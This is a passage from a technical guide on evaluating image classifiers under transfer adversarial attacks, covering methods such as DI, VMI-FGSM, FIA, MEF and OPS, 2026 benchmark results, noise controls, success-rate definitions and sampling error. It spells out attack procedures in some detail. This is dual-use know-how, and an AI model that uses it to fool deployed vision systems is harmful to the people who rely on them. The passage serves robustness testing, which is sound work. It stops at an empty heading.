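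The cheapest is the diverse inputs method, or DI, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, proposed. Before computing each gradient, the program tosses a coin. On heads, it enlarges the 299 by 299 image to a random size below 330 by 330, then adds black borders in random proportions to bring it to exactly 330 by 330. On tails, it leaves the image alone. The update is

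gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(T(xₜ), y) / ‖∇L(T(xₜ), y)‖₁

where T is the random transformation. The gradient passes back through the resizing, so it still applies to the pixels of the original image. A perturbation that works only when every pixel lines up exactly with the substitute's filters will lose its effect once the image moves or changes size, so the attack favours patterns that survive such changes.

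DI needs no extra gradient computations. The padded image has 22% more pixels, so steps that use the transform take slightly longer. If a network accepts only one image size, as many vision transformers do, the padded image must be resized back to that size.

Xie and colleagues tested 5,000 images with ε = 15. With Inception v3 as the substitute, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%, and on ResNet-152 from 27.5% to 47.9%. Transforming the image at every step, instead of half the time, improved transfer further but reduced success on the substitutes.

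They also repeated the winning attack from the 2017 contest, with and without DI, on the top three defences and three official baselines. DI raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%. But all three baselines were among the eight substitutes, so half of that average measures white-box attacks. On the top three defences alone, DI raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%, a larger improvement in transfer than the published average suggests. However, one of those defences used random resizing and padding itself, which gave DI an advantage there.

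### Variance tuning

VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuning version of MI-FGSM, corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images. At every step it adds random noise to the current image N times and computes

V(xₜ) = (average gradient over the N noisy images) − ∇L(xₜ, y)

Despite its name, V is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. It is large where the gradient at the current image is unlike the gradients around it. The usual implementation saves V and adds it to the gradient at the next step, before the division by the L1 norm:

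gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + (∇L(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.5 at the current image but averages 0.1 in the neighbourhood, so V is −0.4. If the gradient at the next step is 0.3, the corrected value is −0.1, and the running sum moves slightly towards darkening the pixel instead of brightening it. Wang and colleagues write the formula with V taken at the current image, so the current gradient cancels out and only the neighbourhood average remains. This shows how close the method is to plain averaging.

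With the usual 20 noisy images, VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, or 210 over ten steps, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The noise can be as large as 1.5ε, because only the final image has to stay within the budget.

Li and colleagues tested whether the correction in variance tuning is useful. They compared it with a simple baseline that averaged gradients, using the same random noise and the same number of gradients per step. The baseline reduced the targets' accuracy more than variance tuning did. They found the same for two other attacks, IR and TAIG, whose inventors had also credited more elaborate mechanisms. Much of the benefit of these attacks apparently comes from averaging gradients over randomly altered inputs.

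### A loss based on internal features

MI-FGSM normally raises the loss at the network's output. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) instead targets features, the values in one of the substitute's middle layers. It is based on the idea that different networks detect similar things, such as fur or wheels, even if their last layers combine them differently.

The program first makes several copies of the original image with random parts masked. For each copy, it computes how fast the correct class's score changes with each feature, then averages the results to get a weight for every feature. Masking changes the less stable details from copy to copy, so averaging tends to leave the features that matter for recognising the object. The attack then lowers

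F(x′) = Σ (weight of feature j) × (value of feature j for x′)

If two features have values of 4 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, F is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 1.4. Lowering F weakens the first feature, which supports the correct class, and strengthens the second, which counts against it. MI-FGSM can lower F by using −F as its loss.

The weights are computed once per image and require one gradient per masked copy. With 30 copies and ten steps, the total is 40 gradients. The ten gradients in the loop pass through only part of the network, so they take less computation than usual.

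In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, FIA helped a weak attack but hurt a stronger one. Adding it to I-FGSM cut the targets' average accuracy from 91.58% to 80.07%, but adding it to a stronger combination of input changes and momentum raised their average accuracy from 42.42% to 54.14%. Wang and colleagues found that later methods with better feature weights consistently outperform FIA, so those are probably a better choice for an evaluator who wants a feature-based attack.

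### Searching for flat regions

Several newer attacks search for the flat regions of high loss described in the previous section. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) improved both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on seven target models by penalizing large gradients near the altered image. The paper's own attack, PGN, builds on this penalty. Flat regions can also have low loss, so an attack needs both flatness and high loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes achieving both as a significant challenge.

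The attack by Qiu and colleagues, whose objective is a high average loss nearby with a small standard deviation, appears in the 2026 benchmark as MEF. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick 20 random points within 2ε of the current image.
2. Move each point by 0.15ε towards a place where the objective is expected to be lower.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective at each moved point.
4. Average the 20 gradients, normalise the result, add it to MI-FGSM's running sum and update the image.

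Moving the points to where the loss is lower makes the attack raise the loss there, instead of relying on points where it is already high. Finding those places would normally take extra gradients, but Qiu's team choose the direction from the gradients of earlier steps, so MEF needs 20 gradients per step, or 200 over ten steps. PGN needs two gradients per sampled point, and the team report better transfer than the previous best method with half the computation. RAP, another earlier attack, uses an inner loop to search for the nearby point with the lowest loss, and needs about 3,400 gradients per image with the settings Qiu's team gave it.

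Two details make it doubtful that MEF works for the stated reason. The weight on the standard deviation is only about 0.0006 at the published settings, so that term can hardly affect the direction of the attack. The final formula uses the difference between two earlier gradients, which on the second step moves the points uphill rather than downhill. The team chose this formula because it transferred better than simply reversing the last gradient. Averaging 20 gradients cannot fully explain MEF's performance, because VMI-FGSM uses about as many and transfers much worse. MEF samples from a wider neighbourhood, which may account for some of the difference.

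### Results in the 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues compared these attacks with the same settings as their MI-FGSM test, which used 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 substitute, ε = 16/255 and ten steps. They tested the resulting images on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

The published averages cover all 13 models, including the ResNet-50 used as the substitute. Almost every attack fools the substitute nearly every time, so including it raises all the averages, especially those of the weakest attacks. The fourth column of the table gives the averages without it.

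| Attack | Gradients per step | Average success, all 13 models (%) | Average without the substitute (%) | Success on DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 13.3 |
| MI-FGSM with DI | 1 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 19.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| MEF | 20 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 44.3 |
| OPS | one per combination of operator and noise | 91.2 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

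OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) had the highest average of any untargeted attack in the benchmark. It adds random noise to the current image, applies transformation operators before the substitute classifies it, and accumulates the gradients from many such combinations. Putting a transformation in front of a network in effect creates a slightly different network, so one substitute can serve as many. Each combination needs its own gradient, so ten operators with ten noise patterns each would need 100 gradients per step. The benchmark's tables do not list the computation each attack needs, so an evaluator should count the gradient computations in its public code before comparing OPS with other attacks.

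*The Power of Decaying Steps*, also from February 2026, treats OPS as the state of the art and gets its best results by combining it with a step size that shrinks during the attack. For targeted attacks, however, OPS averaged 37.7% in the benchmark, compared with 56.6% for L2T, which learns which transformations to combine.

The last column of the table matters because DiffPure is a modern defence that does well against white-box attacks. It adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to restore the image before it is classified. DiffPure looks very safe when tested only with MI-FGSM. However, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), another evaluation of published attacks, had already found that it is vulnerable to transfer attacks, and the OPS result confirms this at 16/255.

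Some weaker attacks also do surprisingly well on DiffPure. TIM, which smooths the gradient before each step, averages 38.8% overall, almost the same as MI-FGSM, but fools DiffPure much more often, 32.3% of the time. Smoothing produces coarser patterns, which probably survive the noise DiffPure adds better than fine ones do.

HGD, a network that removes perturbations, shows how far the attacks have advanced. It won the defence track in 2017, and the repeat of the contest by Xie and colleagues fooled it only 14.9% of the time with MI-FGSM and eight substitutes. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fools a version of it 98.1% of the time with one substitute. (The contest used smaller budgets for many images, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

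The benchmark also tests a plain ensemble attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. Its average success rate of 66.8% includes four white-box results, so the four transformers are a fairer test of transfer. The ensemble fooled them 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on the ResNet-50 alone and 46.7% for VMI-FGSM. The ensemble computes four gradients per step, one for each substitute, which is about a fifth of the computation VMI-FGSM needs.

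Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that equal weights are not the best choice and that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain ensembles. Of the four methods they cite, three have lower averages than the plain ensemble and the fourth is ahead by 0.3 points. A different approach, MBA, does better, averaging 74.1%. It fine-tunes a substitute once and then samples many slightly different versions of it.

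### Unfair comparisons between attacks

An attack's published advantage often depends on what its inventors compared it with. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the 2026 benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM, ten have lower averages than it does. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier papers used inadequate baselines. They also criticise papers that compare input transformations with gradient-based attacks, since the transformations usually perform better and the two can be combined.

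Their first criticism is only partly fair, because VMI-FGSM uses 21 gradients per step and some of the attacks that score below it use about one. GI-FGSM, which starts with a few large steps to build up momentum, averages 44.7%, which is worse than VMI-FGSM but better than MI-FGSM for little extra computation. The criticism is fair for AI-FGTM, which averages 36.3%, less than MI-FGSM.

Differences in computation may also explain why results for DI seem to conflict. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* found that DI beats all the similar attacks that followed it, but most later input transformations beat DI in the 2026 benchmark. Many of these later methods average gradients over several transformed copies of the image at each step, while DI uses only one. Any input transformation can gain from such averaging, so a fair test gives every method the same number of copies.

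TA-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, controls for this by using one altered copy per step for every input transformation. Its best combination adds uniform noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, applies DI, shifts the image and uses a variant of momentum. This combination cut the targets' average accuracy to 42.42% and, like I-FGSM, needs only one gradient per step. Using MI-FGSM's momentum instead made little difference, giving 42.46%. More transformations did not always help, as adding Admix, which blends in a little of another image, weakened the attack and raised the accuracy to 44.11%.

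The same benchmark shows that testing methods only with a weak attack such as I-FGSM can give a misleading ranking. With I-FGSM and a ResNet-50 substitute, two methods that retrain the substitute, RFA and DRA, reduced the targets' accuracy to 47.49% and 48.55%, while the "more Bayesian" method behind MBA reduced it only to 63.40%. With the stronger combination, the more Bayesian method did best, reducing accuracy to 27.09%, and RFA and DRA did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50.

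The choice of networks causes similar problems. Li and colleagues would have reached different conclusions if they had tested only on ResNets and Inception networks, as many earlier papers did. The name of a network is not specific enough either. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used image library, now offers ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which are more robust than the old ones, and they recommend the new parameters. An evaluator should state which version they used for both the substitute and the target.

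Comparisons between attacks can also be unfair because their implementations differ. *BlackboxBench* reduces this problem by implementing 30 transfer attacks and 29 query-based attacks in one codebase. Its 14,950 evaluations cover CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. An evaluator can use its code, or that of either of the other benchmarks, instead of combining programs from separate papers, but still needs to check the budget and number of steps because these differ between benchmarks.

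### Which attacks to run

An evaluator should first run MI-FGSM on one ResNet-50 with the standard settings, which takes 10 gradients per image. It is no longer a strong attack, but almost every paper reports it, so the result shows whether the target and the program behave as expected.

Combining DI with averaged logits from about four substitutes strengthens the attack most for the compute it uses, which is 40 gradients per image. The substitutes should differ in design and include at least one transformer. Li and colleagues found that convolutional networks were 28% to 37% accurate on images crafted on ViT-B, a transformer, while transformers were 37% to 48% accurate on images crafted on ResNet-50. The ensemble should exclude the target and any fine-tuned copies of it, because including them would make the test partly white-box.

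The evaluator should then add at least one of the strongest recent attacks. OPS is the obvious choice for an untargeted test, and MEF is a good alternative that is known to need 200 gradients per image. For 1,000 images, MEF needs 200,000 gradients on one substitute and 800,000 on four. If that is too many, attacking fewer images is better than omitting the strong attack, because a defence such as DiffPure can look safe against MI-FGSM but fail against OPS.

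As with the number of steps, the evaluator should tune these attacks on a model other than the target and on separate images. Li and colleagues chose their settings with 500 separate images, then repeated the final comparison on 15 networks they had not used for tuning.

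## Reporting accuracy beside clean and randomly noised images

Transfer accuracy, the share of crafted images that the target labels correctly, is hard to interpret alone. A target with 50% transfer accuracy may have labelled 95% of the same photographs correctly before the attack, or only 52%. Any large enough change to an image can also cause mistakes, even if no attacker chose it. An evaluator can separate these effects by reporting the target's accuracy separately on the clean images, the same images with random noise, and the copies crafted on the substitute.

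Suppose the target model correctly labels 800 of 1,000 test images when they are clean, 760 with random noise and 500 after MI-FGSM. It already gets 200 wrong when they are clean. Noise lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, which is the harm done by a change of that size in a random direction. The attack lowers it by another 26 points. If the noise was as large as the attack's changes, those 26 points are due to the direction of the attack's changes.

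Noise accuracy usually stays close to clean accuracy, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. If noise accuracy is much lower, ε is large enough for random noise alone to make this target misclassify images, and a low transfer accuracy is weak evidence of a good attack. If transfer accuracy is no lower than noise accuracy, the substitute's gradients did not help the attacker. Either the target is robust or the attack has a bug, so the evaluator should recheck the success rate on the substitute.

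The clean column also shows how much clean accuracy a defence loses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and their consequences mild. For example, the target above scores 80% on clean images and 50% under attack, while a defended one might score 65% and 60%. If a share q of incoming images is adversarial, their accuracies in percent are 80 − 30q and 65 − 5q, which are equal at q = 0.6. The defended target therefore makes fewer mistakes only if more than 60% of the images are adversarial.

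### Matching the noise to the attack

If the random noise is smaller than the attack's changes, the comparison overstates how much the direction of those changes matters. Using the same ε for both does not prevent this, because ε limits only the largest change to any pixel value. The table compares several kinds of noise at ε = 8/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values. The typical change is the RMSE, and the L2 norms use a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

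| Noise | Typical change, in grey levels | L2 norm | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign: +8 or −8 | 8.0 | 1.74 | 8 |
| Uniform between −8 and 8 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Uniform, whole numbers only | 4.9 | 1.06 | 8 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 8, clipped at ±8 | 5.7 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 8, unclipped | 8.0 | 1.74 | no limit |

Sign noise is about the same size as FGSM's changes but larger than MI-FGSM's. At ε = 16, the typical change is 16 grey levels for sign noise and 9.2 for uniform noise, compared with about 12 for PGD with momentum in Chen's measurements. Uniform noise is therefore too weak a control for MI-FGSM, and sign noise is somewhat too strong. Sign noise is the better choice for the main column because, if a target withstands random changes larger than the attack's, size alone is unlikely to explain the attack's success.

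Unclipped Gaussian noise can match the L2 norm of sign noise, but it exceeds the L-infinity budget. About 32% of the values change by more than 8 levels, and the largest change in an image of this size is usually above 25. Gaussian noise suits attacks with an L2 budget, for which the evaluator scales the noise to the same norm as the attack.

Shuffling the pixel changes in each adversarial image gives random noise with exactly the same largest change and L2 norm. The evaluator subtracts the original from the adversarial image, moves the pixel changes to random positions and adds them to the original. In the three-pixel example from the section on crafting, MI-FGSM changed the pixels by 8, 8 and −4, which shuffling might turn into −4, 8 and 8. It is best to move the three colour changes of each pixel together, so that the noise keeps its colours.

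Sign noise and shuffled perturbations are fine-grained, while an attack may produce coarser patterns. This difference matters for a defence such as DiffPure, which is designed to remove random noise and could do well in the noise column for that reason alone. Adding each image's perturbation to a different image preserves the perturbation's size and texture, but it is not a neutral control, because some adversarial patterns, such as those from the generator that Jalwana's team trained, fool a classifier on almost any image. If swapped perturbations reduce accuracy much more than shuffled ones, the attack's patterns are harmful even on images they were not made for.

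The clean, noised and adversarial images must all go through the same processing. On a pure black background, clipping at 0 removes about half of the sign noise and reduces the RMSE to 71% of its nominal value, so the evaluator should measure the RMSE after clipping and rounding. An evaluator who saves the adversarial images as JPG, one of the formats Wang and colleagues suggest, needs to save the clean and noised images as JPG too, or the damage from compression will count as damage from the attack.

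### Average noise and the worst of many draws

For an image near the decision boundary, the classification can depend on the particular random noise drawn. Averaging the results over ten noise draws per image gives a steadier figure and takes little extra computation, since the target only has to classify the images.

This average is different from the random search that Carlini and colleagues recommend as a check on other attacks. In their checklist, the evaluator tries at least 10,000 random draws per image and counts the image as broken if the classifier mislabels it on any draw. Elsewhere they suggest using about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand draws each, starting with large changes and then accepting only smaller ones. Random search should succeed less often than a white-box attack. If it breaks images that the white-box attack could not, the white-box attack can be improved.

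Average accuracy over noise draws and accuracy on each image's worst draw can differ greatly. Suppose every image has a 0.1% chance of failing on each draw. Average accuracy is then 99.9%, but the chance that an image survives 10,000 draws is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so worst-draw accuracy is nearly zero. The average belongs in the main table because a transfer attacker shows the target one crafted image without testing it first, whereas picking the worst of 10,000 draws takes 10,000 queries to the target.

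Random search finds only fairly common failures. Carlini's team calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

### Published noise figures

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) reported accuracy on clean and randomly noised images beside accuracy under attack for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Their normally trained ResNet scored 92.0% on clean images and 87.3% when they added whole numbers drawn uniformly from −8 to 8 to the pixel values. The table gives rounded accuracies at ε = 8 for this network and three others.

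| Classifier | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, normal training | 92 | 87 | 15 | 0 |
| VGG, normal training | 89 | 88 | 46 | 2 |
| ResNet, trained on FGSM images | 91 | 88 | 91 | 7 |
| ResNet, trained on I-FGSM images | 87 | 87 | 52 | 32 |

These were white-box attacks, so the last two columns are not transfer accuracies. The noise was also weaker than FGSM's changes, with a typical size of 4.9 grey levels compared with 8. In the same paper, noise at ε = 16 had a typical size of about 9.5 levels, and the normally trained ResNet scored 76%. With sign noise of 8 levels, its accuracy would probably have been between 76% and 87%, so the direction of FGSM's changes still accounts for at least 60 points or so of the drop in accuracy.

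Accuracy on randomly noised images was nearly the same for all four classifiers, while accuracy under I-FGSM ranged from 0% to 32%. High accuracy on noised images is therefore not evidence of robustness to attacks. It is included to help readers interpret the transfer column.

An evaluator also cannot assume that noise accuracy will be high. Song and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a random label to any image to which a separate model, trained to recognise typical images, assigns a low probability. It randomly labels 175 of the 10,000 clean test images but 9,874 of the noised ones. They calculate that its accuracy would be about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% with noise. An evaluator who reported only clean and transfer accuracy for this classifier could attribute an 80-point drop to the attack when random noise would cause the same drop.

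*Defense That Attacks* (2025) lists clean accuracy beside transfer accuracy under MIG, a relative of MI-FGSM, at ε = 16. The tables in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues omit accuracy on both clean and randomly noised images, which makes one of their results hard to interpret.

### What counts as a successful attack

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of accuracy, and they do not all calculate it over the same images. The example of 1,000 images shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that 490 of the 500 images the target labels correctly under attack were also labeled correctly when clean.

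| | Correct under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 490 | 310 | 800 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The target correctly classified ten images that it had previously got wrong. This can happen when a perturbation pushes an image away from its earlier wrong label. Suppose 40 of the 190 images that the target got wrong both times changed from one wrong label to another.

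The simplest definition, which Wang and colleagues use, counts every image that the target misclassifies under attack, and gives 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. This total includes, as successes for the attacker, the 190 images that the target already misclassified before the attack.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, to separate failures caused by the attack from existing errors. In the example, this gives 310 out of 800, or 38.75%.

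*RobustBlack*, by Djilani and colleagues, uses a third definition, which counts every image whose predicted label changes. The total is 310 + 10 + 40 = 360, or 36%. They wanted a measure that does not depend on the target's clean accuracy, but this one includes ten images that the attack corrected and forty that it moved from one wrong label to another.

| Definition | Calculation | Result | Used by |
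|---|---|---|---|
| All misclassified images | 500 / 1,000 | 50% | Wang and colleagues |
| Initially correct images that become wrong | 310 / 800 | 38.75% | *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* |
| All changed predictions | 360 / 1,000 | 36% | Djilani and colleagues |

Some definitions also involve the substitute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an attack succeeds only if both models misclassify the image. If 900 of the 1,000 crafted images fool the substitute and 480 of those also fool the target, the rate is 48%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that this joint rate depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the substitute, so it defines transfer as a conditional probability. For instance, counting only the 900 images that fooled the substitute gives 480 / 900, or 53.3%.

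A paper's figures may not have been computed with its stated formula. Djilani's team report a robust accuracy of 34.96% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a 43.84% success rate against it for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. If that success rate covers only images that were initially classified correctly, the clean accuracy is 34.96 / (1 − 0.4384), or about 62%, which is plausible for this kind of network. If it covers all changed predictions, as the formula states, 21% of the images must have had the same wrong label before and after the attack. That is also possible, and the underlying counts would be needed to tell which definition was used.

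An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Djilani and colleagues report that MI-FGSM succeeds on 1.68% of images against this ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. The model's clean accuracy is 62%, so it misclassifies 38% of the images before the attack, and the attack adds about one percentage point. Under the simplest definition, which counts every misclassified image as a success, the same experiment would have a success rate of about 39%.

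### The adversarially trained column of the 2026 benchmark

That calculation helps explain a result in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9% against VGG-16, but 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against the benchmark's adversarially trained model. It would be odd for attacks of such different strength to score almost the same against one network, but we would expect this if most of the 40% were errors the model also makes on clean images.

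The published tables don't include this model's clean accuracy on the benchmark's 1,000 images, so the evidence is indirect. The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which describes a quick form of adversarial training and applies it to ImageNet with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Other adversarially trained ResNet-50s have a clean accuracy of 60.59% in *Defense That Attacks* and 60.206% in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). They misclassify 39% to 40% of clean images, very close to the benchmark's figures.

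However, the benchmark's images may be easier to classify than the ones used to measure those accuracies. ADA, an attack that uses a generator, leaves the HGD defence wrong on only 1.4% of them, so HGD can't have made many errors on the clean versions. The images may also be easier for the adversarially trained model. ADA also has the lowest untargeted score against that model, 38.4%. Attacks seldom correct many misclassified images, so the model's error rate on the clean images is unlikely to be much above 38.4%, but it could be lower.

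If the error rate on clean images is below 40%, something else must explain the rest of the errors. The size of the perturbations seems to matter little here, although the budget of 16/255 is four to eight times the budgets used in training, and changes that large might cause errors in any direction. I-FGSM's changes are much smaller than FGSM's, yet their scores differ by only three images in 1,000. Clean errors probably account for most of the 40%, and MI-FGSM adds at most a few points. Anyone with the model and the images could check this by running the model once on the originals.

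The targeted results are consistent with this. An error on a clean image counts as a targeted success only if the wrong label matches the attacker's target, which is rare among a thousand classes. Every targeted attack but one scores between 0.0% and 0.3% against this model. These low scores are weaker evidence, because targeted attacks also do badly against some undefended networks. The exception, OPS, scores 45.2%. That is oddly far above its 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16, so someone should repeat the test.

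Some attacks still work against the adversarially trained model. MI-FGSM scores 40.6% against it, the untargeted version of OPS scores 60.9%, and DRA, which fine-tunes the substitute, scores 70.8%. Subtracting the floor of about 38% leaves roughly 2 points of damage for MI-FGSM, 22 for OPS and 32 for DRA, a much larger relative difference than the raw scores show. The floor also adds about 3 points to every attack's average over the benchmark's 13 models.

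### Choosing the images

The evaluator should choose the images before running any attack and use the same ones in all three columns. A random sample from the target's test set works well if the target was not trained on any of those images. A published list is better for comparison with other work. Djilani and colleagues, for example, use the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

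Many evaluators keep only images that the target model labels correctly. Clean accuracy is then 100% by construction, and the three definitions of success in the table above give the same number. Evaluators still have to report clean accuracy on the full sample, or readers cannot see how much a defence reduced it.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* argues that counting only initially correct images makes it easier to compare targets with different clean accuracies. This does keep existing errors out of the comparison, but the targets may then be tested on different images. If one target labels 800 images correctly and another only 500, the second is attacked on a smaller and probably easier set, which may make it look more robust. An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the success rate on the images that both targets labelled correctly.

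If a study keeps only images that every model classifies correctly, as Dong and colleagues did, all the target models start with 100% clean accuracy. But such images probably lie further from the decision boundaries than average, so the attack may succeed less often on them than on ordinary photographs.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A different sample of images would give slightly different results. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% confidence interval is

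p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy near 50%, the interval is about ±10 points for 100 images, ±3 points for 1,000 and ±1 point for 10,000. The example's success rate of 38.75% comes from 800 images, so its interval is ±3.4 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 1,000 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and nearly all of the benchmark's targeted scores against the adversarially trained model fall within that range.

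Repeating an attack on the same images measures variation between runs, not sampling error. Djilani's team report MI-FGSM's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 as 1.68% ± 0.00. The spread is zero because the attack has no random element and produces the same adversarial images every time, but with 5,000 images the sampling error is still about ±0.4 points. Repeated noise draws have the same limitation, since ten draws on each of 1,000 images give 10,000 results from a sample of only 1,000 images.

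Because all three columns use the same images, the evaluator can compare them image by image, which is more precise than comparing two separate percentages. Let b be the number of images that are correct only in the first column and c the number that are correct only in the second. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96·√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

In the example, suppose noise makes 55 correct images wrong and 15 wrong images correct. Accuracy then drops by 4.0 ± 1.6 points. Treating the two columns as separate samples would widen the interval to ±3.6, making the drop barely distinguishable from chance. Between clean and attacked images, where b is 310 and c is 10, the drop is 30.0 ± 3.0 points with the paired interval, compared with ±4.0 if the columns are treated as separate samples.

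Percentages alone don't show whether two attacks differ by more than chance, because that depends on which images each attack fooled the target on. In the adversarially trained column, MI-FGSM fooled the target on nine more images than I-FGSM. If the attacks had different outcomes on only those nine images, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If instead 30 images fooled the target only under MI-FGSM and 21 only under I-FGSM, it would arise about a quarter of the time. Publishing the predicted label for every image would let readers make such comparisons themselves.

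### Results for each substitute

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of substitute model, which can affect the success rate far more than the sample of images does. Changing the substitute moved MI-FGSM's success rate on one of Dong's targets by 15 percentage points. Averaging over substitutes would hide this variation, so each substitute needs its own row.

It is also useful to count how many images the target labels correctly whichever substitute the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of per-image count over picking the attack with the lowest average accuracy. If accuracy is 50% with one substitute and 56% with another, the share of images labelled correctly in both cases could be anywhere from 6% to 50%, depending on how many of the same photographs are misclassified with both. To achieve the combined result, an attacker would need several attempts per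 image or the luck to choose the right substitute each time.

The deepfake paper distinguishes two versions of this worst case. One covers every available substitute except the target. The stricter one also excludes substitutes with the target's exact backbone, the main part of its architecture, but still allows some overlap in training data. Reporting both shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the architecture.

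### The finished table and its settings

The table below shows the example formatted for publication, with invented figures for a second substitute. The intervals use the simple formula, and the counts in the noise row are averages over ten draws.

| Images shown to the target | Accuracy, % | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Success on the 800 initially correct images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
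| Clean | 80.0 ± 2.5 | – | – | – |
| Random sign noise | 76.0 ± 2.6 | 55 | 15 | 6.9 |
| MI-FGSM, substitute A | 50.0 ± 3.1 | 310 | 10 | 38.8 |
| MI-FGSM, substitute B | 56.0 ± 3.1 | 252 | 12 | 31.5 |
| Correct with both substitutes | 43.0 ± 3.1 | 375 | 5 | 46.9 |

Another evaluator should be able to reproduce every row from the settings published with it:

- Target: architecture, exact version of the weights, preprocessing and any defence.
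- Images: their source, how the evaluator selected them, and a list of file names or identifiers.
- Substitutes: architecture, weights, training data, clean accuracy and the white-box success rate of the attack on each.
- Attack: the norm, ε, α, T and μ, whether it is targeted, and how the evaluator chose these values.
- Noise: type, size, number of draws and random seed.
- Measured size: the largest change and the RMSE for both the noised and the crafted images, after saving.
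- Success: the formula, including which images are in the denominator.
- Computation: the number of gradients per image, since Wang and colleagues ask papers to report what an attack costs to run.
- Files: the code, the saved images and the predicted labels for all versions of each image.

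## What the accuracy shows about robustness

Transfer accuracy can reveal weaknesses in a classifier but can't rule them out. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the target labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, whereas a transfer attack tests only one perturbation per image, chosen without using the target. An image that the target mislabels under that perturbation can't count towards robust accuracy, but the target might also mislabel some of the remaining images under a different perturbation. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed transfer accuracy and may be far lower.

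The cat-and-dog classifier shows how far transfer accuracy can exceed robust accuracy. Only one of the sixteen ways of moving the image's four pixels up or down by 8 changes the label. An attacker whose substitute has the wrong sign on the fourth weight tries one of the other fifteen, and the target still labels the image "cat". Transfer accuracy on that image is 100%, but robust accuracy is 0%. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the number of possible altered images has about 185,000 digits.

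Adding attacks can lower the bound but never raise it. In the example of 1,000 images, the target labelled 430 correctly under the attacks from both substitutes, but it had mislabelled five of those when they were clean. A clean image counts as a change of zero, which is within the budget, so those five are not robust. At most 425 images, or 42.5%, can be robust.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Djilani and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Some methods prove a lower bound instead, and Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof to any attack where one is available. When they wrote in 2019, though, most such methods worked only on networks designed for them. A proof also covers only the images the evaluator checked.

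### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An evaluator can find out how loose the transfer bound is by attacking the target directly. The standard tool is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Because the evaluator has no step size to tune, a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad one. Square Attack uses no gradients, which gives some protection against gradient masking.

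RobustBench ranks published classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its ImageNet ranking uses a budget of 4/255 and the same images for every classifier, so the scores are comparable. They are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because AutoAttack is not adapted to any particular defence.

### How transfer compares with AutoAttack

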